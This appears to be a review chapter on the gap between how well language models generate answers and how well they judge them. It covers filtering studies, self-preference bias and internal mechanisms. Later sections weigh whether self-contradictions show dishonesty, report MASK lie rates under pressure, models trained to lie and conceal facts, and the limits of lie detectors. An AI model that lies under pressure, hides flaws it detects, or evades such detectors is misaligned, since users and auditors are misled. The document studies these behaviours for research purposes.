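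Judging can be easier or harder than producing, depending on the task. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than filling in the grid, because a solver only has to confirm that no digit repeats in a row, column or box. But checking a long summary for subtle errors may be harder than writing a passable one, because a reader has to compare every claim with the source. Davidson and colleagues separate computational tasks, such as sudoku, from factual and aesthetic ones. In a factual task, judging means recognizing an answer instead of recalling it. In an aesthetic task, a model may recognize prose that is better than anything it could write.

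### What a validator adds to a generator

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-validation gap as the improvement that a model gets from filtering its answers through its own judgments. (They say "verification" where this text says "validation".) Let f be the generator and J(f) the average quality of its answers, such as the share that are right. The validator g scores each answer, and a rule w turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a new generator, f[w]. The gap is

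gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f).

In the simplest version, the weight is 1 if the validator accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is then the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

Suppose the generator answers a question correctly with probability p, and the validator accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), so

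gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly (p = 0.6), then accepts 90% of its right answers (a = 0.9) and 30% of its wrong ones (b = 0.3) when it checks them. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to about 82%. Filtering improves accuracy only if the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A model that accepts everything it generates never contradicts itself, so it gains nothing from checking its own work.

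Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models of several sizes. The table shows their results for three Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. For trivia, it gives the larger of the gaps under two filtering rules.

| Model size (parameters) | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
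| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy on sudoku but barely helped the smaller ones, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that most models have seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus, so the smaller ones lack the reasoning ability to apply the rules. They did not test this explanation.

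Experiments that paired models of different sizes tested how the gap depends on the generator and the validator separately. Using a larger validator with the same generator widened the gap, while using a larger generator with the same validator narrowed it, probably because the larger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. The difficulty of judging therefore depends on which model made the mistakes as well as on the type of task.

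### Better models and harder questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 500 questions that people had asked on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and that nobody there had answered. Because the questions had no known answers, Nie and colleagues needed validators to judge the models' answers. To find out how well models could judge such answers, they first used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts.

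OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged answers with 65% accuracy. Accuracy at judging rose faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to the stronger o3, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models become more capable.

These two percentages are hard to compare, because guessing gives a much higher score on yes/no judgments than on open questions. Most of the answers were also wrong. In the main comparison of validators, only about 65 of 500 were right, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, compared with 85.4% for the best validator.

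Acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are more informative. With a simple prompt, o3-mini accepted 97% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. The stronger model, o3, accepted 78% and 45%, a difference of about 34 points, so it was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91% and 89%, so its approval gave almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

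Nie and colleagues also found that a model can be better than another at answering questions but worse at judging answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged answers more accurately with the simple prompt. Because most answers were wrong, o3 may have done better partly by rejecting more answers.

A stricter validator checked each answer to the unsolved questions in three stages. Models' answers to 144 questions passed. People could check the answers to 91 of those questions, and they accepted an answer to only 10. The wrong answers often cited references that don't exist, which the validator had missed. A model can easily write a plausible reference, but to detect a false one, a validator has to know the literature or look the reference up.

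Across a wider range of models, those that write better responses also tend to be better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how good their responses to users were and by how well they judged pairs of responses. Both rankings used GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.97 on one set of instructions and 0.84 on another.

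Liu and colleagues calculated these correlations after dropping the difficult cases, which were the pairs for which GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the responses. This removed more than half of the pairs in each set, and the correlations were much lower without it. Using GPT-4o for both rankings may also have raised the correlations, since a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's would do well on both. However, when Liu and colleagues combined their judging test with a test of following instructions, the resulting ranking of 23 models correlated at 0.94 with a ranking based on people's votes.

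The rank correlation between how well models generate answers and how well they judge them can be high even when models often contradict themselves. For example, if every model rejected a third of its own answers, the best generator could still be the best judge.

### Knowing enough to recognize an answer

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between producing and judging answers on trivia, and argue that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, so judging adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues did find a gap when they trained their eight open models on the invented facts. Every model learned to judge whether an answer was right before it could produce the answer. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in one small model.

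The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. Because the researchers controlled the training, these experiments show that exposure to a fact affects the two abilities differently. Judging needs less exposure, plausibly because a validator only has to choose between yes and no, whereas a generator has to spell out the whole answer, though this is still a conjecture. A faint association between a disease and its cure may be enough to judge an answer but not to produce one.

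Models in wide use show a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. Correcting for chance lowers that average to 68%, which is still above the 50% for producing scores. The 50% needs almost no correction because a final score is almost impossible to guess.

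The conflict with the trivia result probably arises because the two studies had models judge different kinds of answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer and a false one, while Song and colleagues used only answers the model had produced. If a model can recognize an answer but almost never produces it, p is close to zero in the formula for the gap, and filtering can't help.

An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues supports this explanation. Their three models answered 21.2% of questions correctly when they gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable next token. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a classifier of the model's internal activity to choose the best one. It rose to 32.0% when they also added the right answer to any set of samples that lacked it. A test that uses only a model's own answers would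 miss most of the improvement from 21.2% to 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and computing the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. They use a classifier for the internal score and compare it with the model's probability of producing each answer and its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

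One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 76% to "BMW" and about 1% to "Volvo". Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer ranked higher in three pairs by the probability of producing it, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the classifier's score.

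A generate-then-judge test would probably miss the problem, because the same model gave "True" a probability of 94% for "BMW", a wrong answer that it often generated. It gave "True" a probability of 98% for "Volvo Buses", a right answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

Asking a model to judge answers ranked them better than its probability of producing them, for every model and type of question. Some of this advantage may come from wording, since an unusual phrasing can make a right answer improbable. The classifier did better still, beating the best score based on output probabilities by a relative 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The researchers trained it on labeled answers to other questions, so it may have learned something about which answers tend to be right. The results are strong evidence that judging can draw on information that rarely affects what these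 models produce, but they don't explain why it rarely does. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

### Choosing among one's own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models were better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them together and chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared the quality of its choice with that of a random answer from the same set.

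They tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open-ended instructions. Choosing beat answering by a statistically significant margin in only two of the comparisons. On trivia, GPT-4-turbo was right 79.9% of the time when it answered and 80.1% when it chose. The smallest Llama 2 model fell from 37.1% when it answered to 20.2% when it chose, which is worse than chance.

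The absence of a significant advantage doesn't prove there was none. Four of the strongest models were slightly better at choosing answers than at generating them on nearly every task. The test also leaves little room for improvement, because choosing matters only when the answers in a set differ in quality. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect validator can't choose a better one.

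Jiang and colleagues then made the wrong options easier to reject. For trivia, they replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions, and the models became much more accurate at choosing answers than at generating them. For mathematics, they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100, which also improved the models' choices. This is direct evidence that the models could reject some errors but had trouble rejecting the plausible ones they generated themselves.

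They also suggest that models may have trouble judging because developers train them to predict the next token, which resembles producing more than judging. Two older models trained to fill in missing passages did have a larger advantage when choosing, at 5.8 and 4.2 percentage points on trivia. But those models also differed in training data and other ways, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

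### Reasoning effort and the form of the question

A generator often writes out its reasoning, while a validator may have to answer yes or no immediately. Song and colleagues tested whether this matters on mathematics problems. When they filtered answers by the probability that the validator would say "Correct", several medium-sized models did no better or did worse. When the validator explained its judgment first, all the medium and large models improved. The researchers changed only how the model judged, so the method clearly caused some of the difference, although the two methods also used different scales.

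More reasoning helps less when the model lacks a fact, because a model can redo a sum by reasoning but usually can't work out the score of an old basketball game. Davidson and colleagues found that increasing the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 didn't meaningfully change how often they produced facts correctly or how well they judged them overall. GPT 5.4 became more willing to accept both true and false statements, while Gemini 3 became less biased toward acceptance.

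As of December 2026, no one appeared to have published a repeat of Jiang and colleagues' test on reasoning models. o3 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a validator, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had low incoherence scores, which suggests indirectly that reasoning helps on some tasks. But a reasoning model can check its work before it answers. If it catches the easy mistakes then, a separate validator will be left with mostly difficult ones, and choosing among finished answers might help no more than it did for older models.

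The wording of a judging question can also add difficulty beyond that of the judgment itself. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) took this idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't remember all of its parts. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions.

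In one comparison, the models had to continue a pattern of digits. They did better when the researchers checked which of several listed answers had the highest probability than when the models had to write the answer. In another, the researchers either asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical or compared the sentences' probabilities. The models generally did worse when asked. A yes/no validator should therefore benefit from not having to produce the answer, but having to interpret a question about it should make it less accurate.

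Both differences tended to shrink as models grew, and the trend was statistically significant on three of four tasks. So Hu and Frank showed that the form of a test can hide what a small model can do. It is only a conjecture that this explains contradictions in today's large models, particularly because developers now train models extensively to answer such questions.

### Favoring one's own text

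A validator may also favor text that it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied this with summaries of news articles. Training on a small number of examples could make a model much better at recognizing its own summaries. Across models trained on different tasks, those that recognized their own summaries more reliably also preferred them more strongly. The paper rejects several other explanations for this correlation, but describes its results as initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

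A model's preference for its own text isn't always a bias, because the text may be better. *UQ* avoids this problem by comparing the share of answers that a validator approved with the share that were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own answers more than other models' answers. OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers as well as their own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated all models' answers. Recognizing its own work can't explain why Claude overrated other models, but endorsement bias could. Models from the same company may also make similar mistakes and miss them in one another's work.

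Researchers have since tried to separate these explanations. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reruns the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues with GPT-5 as an outside judge of quality. It also repeats an experiment that paraphrases answers or replaces words with synonyms. These changes should weaken a model's preference for its own answers if the model prefers them because it recognizes their style, but should make little difference if it prefers them because it believes the same wrong answer.

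If a model favors its own text, its judgments in a generate-then-judge test would usually agree with its answers more often. That bias could explain why a model accepts its own mistakes, but not why it rejects its own answers.

### Separate mechanisms inside the model

Researchers can also look for a cause in the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and components called attention heads pass information from one position in the text to another. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced which parts of four small models affected their judgments of simple addition problems.

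In one example, the text reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". To judge it, the models relied on attention heads that compare the digits of the two totals but don't check the sum. If both totals are 16, they match, and the error is much harder for the models to detect. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of such cases correctly, even though all four models could calculate the sums perfectly.

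The timing of the two processes seems to explain the failure. The models' middle layers checked whether the numbers matched, but the correct sum became readable only in later layers. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, accuracy on the matching errors rose by around 81 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the model had calculated the sum too late to use it in its judgment. It also suggests why writing out the reasoning can help, since a sum the model has already written is available from the first layer on.

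The experiment covered only the addition of two single-digit numbers, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes out its reasoning. They trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from checking its own solutions. They found similar components in the model they had started from and in a general reasoning model from DeepSeek.

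These studies show that a model can use different parts to judge an answer than to calculate it, and that a few parts can be essential for checking. Neither study establishes how much producing and judging share internal representations in large models, or in non-arithmetic tasks such as writing a slant rhyme.

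## When a model rejects its own claim: mistake, confusion or dishonesty

Suppose a company uses a language model as a travel agent, with instructions that mention a commission on treks up Mount Kenya. The model tells a customer that Mount Kenya is the highest mountain in Africa. In a fresh conversation, the same model correctly calls that statement false, because Kilimanjaro is higher. Lying to make a sale is one of at least four possible explanations, and the only dishonest one.

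| Explanation | What happened | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in producing | The generator usually names Kilimanjaro but went wrong this time | New samples usually name Kilimanjaro, with or without the commission |
| Slip in judging | The model takes Mount Kenya to be the highest, and the validator's "false" was the accident | The verdict changes with the wording, while answers to open questions keep naming Mount Kenya |
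| No stable view | The model has no settled answer | Answers vary even under neutral prompts |
| Dishonesty | The model made the claim while taking it to be false | Neutral answers always name Kilimanjaro, and the false claim appears when there is a reason to mislead |

Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that takes Mount Kenya to be the highest mountain is wrong when it says so, but it is honest.

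### Telling the explanations apart

The easiest check is to repeat both requests. If the generator names Kilimanjaro in 19 of 20 new conversations, the original claim was probably a slip. Such slips seem common, since most of the failed tests that Cho and colleagues reran did not fail every time.

But a mistake can also be consistent, like the addition errors that a small model usually missed in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. A tester who repeated the judging question would mostly have received the same wrong verdict. Rewording the question is better, as is asking an open one, such as which mountain is the highest in Africa.

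If the answers vary even under neutral prompts, neither of the original replies shows what the model takes to be true. Such a model may misrepresent how sure it is, but it isn't lying about the mountain. In a report on its model Opus 5, Anthropic describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A model that misrepresents its confidence this way may still be giving its sincere best guess.

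If the model is being dishonest, its false claim should follow the incentive. A tester can move the commission to Kilimanjaro treks and see whether the claim about Mount Kenya disappears. If it does, the claim probably wasn't a chance mistake. But the model may have treated its instructions as a role to play, or the instructions may have changed which answer it takes to be true. The model's internal activity could help distinguish these explanations if it showed that the model represented Kilimanjaro as the right answer while writing "Mount Kenya".

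### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

A model can also mislead by omission, for example by presenting a summary without disclosing a flaw it can detect. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of undisclosed knowledge in early OpenAI models. They trained each model to answer questions, to say whether an answer has flaws, and to describe a flaw. In one example, an answer gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Because the same model learned all three tasks, a gap in performance between them shouldn't come from a difference in knowledge.

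To put the three abilities on one scale, they measured how much each could improve the model's answers:

- G is the average quality of a single answer.
- D is the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it rates as less likely to have flaws.
- C is the quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

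D − C then estimates how much the model can detect but cannot explain to a person. The difference was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle in which the model has to make a formula true. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. As the models improved, the difference on summaries stayed about the same.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate". These are different cases, because a model that can't put a flaw into words isn't hiding it. The experiment also gave the models no reason to hide flaws. Part of the gap may not involve knowledge of flaws, since, as the researchers point out, a model could recognize the writing style of workers whose answers tend to be poor and mark an answer down without detecting anything specific. But the person who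 judges the critiques throws out invalid ones, which helps C and could make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Questioning a model about references it invented

Early chatbots often invented books and articles. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could detect references it had invented. They asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search found no match. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and ChatGPT 59.6%. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with the search on at least 99.

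The researchers then questioned each model about its titles in separate conversations. They asked ten times whether the reference exists (a direct query) and three times who wrote it (an indirect query). The indirect query is modeled on police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. In one example, a model confirmed that a survey of communication complexity existed, but named three authors in one conversation and two entirely different ones in another.

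Both methods worked well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best direct query and 0.878 for the indirect query. (AUC is another name for AUROC, so guessing would give 0.5.) The indirect query did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Both methods worked poorly for the smallest Llama 2 model.

Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can in this sense be said to "know" when it is inventing references, but that doesn't make the inventions lies. If the model lists different authors in each of three conversations, the simplest explanation is that it has no stable view of who the authors are. A consistent "no" to the direct query looks more like a problem with how the reference was generated, since the original prompt demanded five titles and didn't say the model could give fewer. A model that could recall only three real titles had to invent two or disobey the prompt.

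Some made-up references also passed the check. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three conversations it credited the book to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The title suggested the same wrong guess every time, so the model could repeat its earlier answer without remembering it.

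### Comparing a neutral answer with an answer under pressure

A test for dishonesty needs a situation in which the model has some reason to mislead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 such situations for *The MASK Benchmark*. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reuses some of the MASK prompts, gives an attorney who has to defend a client's reputation and a travel agent who works on commission as typical cases.

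In MASK, Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intent that someone accept S as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so Ren and colleagues use a practical definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

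Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page for the benchmark's public leaderboard, sets out the steps:

1. The tester gives the model the pressure prompt once and records its statement.
2. In a neutral setting, the tester asks about the same fact three times. One such question is whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo.
3. If the three answers agree, the tester asks two related questions.
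4. If these also fit, the model has a belief. If anything conflicts, the example counts as "no belief" and can't count as a lie.
5. Another language model works out which version of the fact each reply supports, and a program compares the statement with the belief.

The related questions apply only to yes/no facts. The tester skips the neutral questions when the pressure prompt supplies the facts, because the model has just been told the truth.

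The neutral repeats help rule out two innocent explanations, since a model that has no stable view, or whose judgment slipped once, will usually fail them. They can't rule out a slip in the statement made under pressure, because the tester collects only one such statement. But slips are unlikely to explain rates as high as those Ren and colleagues report. Across the ten models they list, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The automated scoring is a larger source of error. On 150 examples that the researchers also labeled by hand, it gave the same final result 86.4% of the time.

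Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own statements, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of its role. Its non-evasive answers matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of cases. They treat this as support for the labels, but the support is modest. Given how often GPT-4o lied by their measure, a model that always answered that it had lied would probably have matched 60% to 70% of the labels. The follow-up is also another judgment by the same model, so it may contain the same errors as the neutral answers.

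### What a MASK score can hide

The usual honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. A model can therefore raise its score by evading the question or by having no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, so it scores 73.4%. But no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet neither lied nor told the truth in at least 27%. Scale Labs acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score, and reports that evasive and no-belief cases together make up roughly 25% to 35% of each model's results.

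One of the study's best-known findings is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Larger models also pass the belief checks more often, so more of their false statements are eligible to count as lies. This alone could explain some of the negative correlation. In the forum post announcing the work, *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers say that other versions of the score give somewhat weaker correlations, and that they are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

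Some of the lies that MASK counts may also not be assertions by the model. In about a fifth of the examples on the leaderboard, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another eighth someone asks it for disinformation. A model that complies may be helping a user deceive others, which can be harmful, but it isn't necessarily asserting the falsehoods itself, just as a ghostwriter doesn't assert everything in a client's speech. Ren and colleagues say they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check for it separately.

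Scores have risen a lot since 2025. On the leaderboard in October 2026, GPT-4o scored 60% and the best models about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning turned on, scored 95%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's reports, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it covers, against 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic also found its later model Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

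The lowest rates of lying come from a changed version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, reports dishonesty of 1.90%, compared with 0.67% for Grok 4.5. According to a critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had reported 71.9% for a coding model in 2025. But xAI no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and is aware of it. This rule is reasonable because an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, but most pressure prompts assign a role. If a grader excuses a false answer because the model was playing a travel agent, the customer is still misled. Unless the same model is graded under both rules, nobody can tell how much of the fall reflects better behavior.

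A high score may also be a poor guide to behavior in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models that process images as well as text, and found no statistically significant relation between their scores and how often they won a social deduction game as the impostor. With 12 models, only a strong relation would have been significant, and winning takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive.

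### From contradiction to dishonesty

The argument that a self-contradicting model must be dishonest goes like this:

1. The model asserted X.
2. In a separate conversation, it called X false.
3. What a model says when it judges a claim is what it takes to be true.
4. So the model took X to be false when it asserted X.
5. Asserting what one takes to be false is dishonest.

Premise 3 is the weak one, because the validator's verdict is only another output. Claude 3.5, acting as validator, rejected a correct answer about third cousins that it had just worked out, and it would be odd to call that answer a lie. One could also assume that the generator was sincere and the validator lied. The contradiction gives no reason to prefer either version.

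The step to 4 can also fail, because even if the verdict shows what the model takes to be true when it judges, the model may not have taken the same thing to be true when it wrote. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on replaced facts tended to accept both the old answer and the new one. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in the context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier work required only that the model hold the contrary belief in some context.

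MASK strengthens premise 3 by requiring five consistent answers instead of one. Another approach is to give the model a motive to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its examples of lies from the Liars' Bench dataset, and counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The instruction and the contradiction together make a mistake unlikely, but this method only captures lies that the model was told to tell.

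### Consistent liars and sincere errors

A model can also be dishonest without ever contradicting itself. Let b be the set of claims that a model takes to be true, and h the set that it presents as true. In a generate-then-judge test, the generator takes its answer from h. If the validator also judges by h, it accepts the answer, and b never enters into it. The test gives the same result in three situations:

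- h and b are the same, and both are correct.
- h and b are the same, and both are wrong. The model sincerely holds a false belief.
- h differs from b. The model lies, and tells the same lie when it judges.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent, but they accept that a model can satisfy a measure of consistency with answers so cautious that they never conflict. They also note that checking a model's stated confidence against its accuracy requires correct answers from outside the model.

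MASK has the same limitation. It relies on the model to answer sincerely when the prompt is neutral, so a model that also lied under neutral prompts would appear honest but misinformed. Something like this happens with models trained by their developers to avoid politically sensitive facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found lies in 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's ordinary chat replies on such topics. When the model continued a text instead of replying to a user, that figure fell to 5.6%, and the share of relevant facts it mentioned rose from about 15% to 62%. The model had facts that it often left out of its ordinary replies.

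It is hard to lie consistently across many kinds of question. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to act on the assumption that its user is a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, the model replies that it has no information, but when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. A model can easily repeat a denial in every conversation, but if it uses a fact, it will tend to reveal it somewhere. The best questions for catching a consistent liar therefore depend on the fact without mentioning it. These questions don't always work. On average, the most successful versions of this model showed the expected gender in 78% of such cases.

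### Evidence from inside the model

Even if a model's statements are consistently false, its internal activity might reveal the lie. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model that was told to conceal answers it knew. One detector used only the output probabilities, such as how strongly the model favored its reply. It separated false answers from honest ones almost perfectly when the model gave the false answers with little confidence (AUC 0.99), but much less well for the most confident false answers (0.68). A second detector, which read the model's internal activity, stayed near 0.95 throughout. These results are consistent with confident lies resembling honest answers in the output probabilities, though the experiment covers only one model and one way of making it lie.

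*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes, which are classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is truthful. The test used 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who deny well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. A probe that does well on ordinary data may therefore be detecting something that usually accompanies falsehood, such as an instruction to play a part.

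Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. Their four detectors were:

- another language model that reads the subject's written reasoning as well as its reply
- a probe of internal activity during the reply
- a probe of internal activity as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions

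The researchers scored the four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. Across 31 open models instructed to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable models. The researchers then tested the detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie. The median score fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the reply probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed that the model believed otherwise.

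They had to select the lies this way because of a problem that affects the whole field. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. The model isn't lying in either case, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of contrary beliefs in most of the seven families of trained liars they surveyed. To show that a model is lying, researchers first have to establish what it believes, which requires a way of detecting lies. Some method could therefore catch every confirmed liar in these studies, so researchers can't use them to estimate how well a detector would do against a model that no method has caught.

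### Contradictions as a filter

A contradiction can still be a good reason to look more closely. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors are far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, but could plausibly serve as one auditing tool among several. A detector can be useful for auditing even if it responds to something that merely tends to accompany lying.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and is dishonest in 100 of them. Its validator later rejects 80 of the dishonest claims, along with 10% of the other 9,900. That leaves 1,070 claims to examine, of which 7.5% are dishonest, compared with 1% of all claims. Calling every rejected claim dishonest would be wrong more than nine times in ten. But an examiner who used the rejections as a filter would find 80 of the 100 dishonest claims by checking about a tenth of the total. A random selection of the same size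 would contain about 11. The other 990 contradictions are also worth examining, because each contains at least one wrong reply.

Agrawal and colleagues propose using their queries to remove doubtful references from a list. Running every method on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 in 2023, or seven cents a title. They still called the approach impractically expensive and said that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate. The filter is most useful for claims that are harder to look up.

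Checking only the claims a model rejects is much less useful when the model repeats its lies. If the validator in the example endorsed 80 of the 100 dishonest claims, those 80 lies would pass as agreements, and only 2% of the 1,010 claims left to check would be dishonest. The number of contradictions would hardly change, so the examiner couldn't tell from it that more lies were getting through. To find out how many do, the examiner also has to check a random sample of the claims on which the model agreed with itself, using evidence other than the model's own verdicts.

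## Whether a model's statements about itself match what it does

In a generate-then-judge test, the tester asks a model about a text it has already written. People also ask a model about its own behavior. Someone choosing a model might ask how it would react to a pushy user, and someone who has just used one might ask whether it followed every instruction. The replies are self-reports, and a tester can compare them with what the model does.

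### Comparing a description with a set of replies

Pres and colleagues give a general form for this comparison. The tester collects a set of the model's ordinary replies,

D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)},

where yᵢ is the model's reply to the prompt xᵢ. The tester also asks a question about the model's behavior, x_meta, and receives a self-report, y_meta. A function φ compares the self-report with the whole set D. It gives 0 if the two are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The self-report can describe something that many replies have in common, such as being helpful, or a difference between two cases, such as refusing one request but not another.

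Suppose a model states that it would change its answer about 5% of the time if a user asked "Are you sure?". A tester asks the model 200 questions, follows each answer with "Are you sure?", and finds that it changes 60 answers, or 30%. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any question, because the self-report is only about whether the answers change. When a model rejects its own slant rhyme, the mistake could be in the rhyme or the verdict, but here the mistake is in the self-report, because it describes the behavior that the tester measured.

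A statement about accuracy is different. If a model puts its chance of answering a question correctly at q, the tester has to sample N answers, mark each one aᵢ = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compare q with

(a₁ + … + a_N) / N.

The model's replies alone can't show which of its answers are correct. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 20 samples and puts its chance of being right at 95%. The replies are consistent with each other, so only someone who knows that the capital is Canberra can tell that the estimate is badly wrong. If the model had instead estimated a 95% chance of repeating its answer, the 20 samples would have been enough to check that estimate.

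A program can detect some behaviors, such as a changed answer, but a person or another model has to judge others, such as whether a reply was polite or broke a rule. The judge's mistakes then affect the result.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

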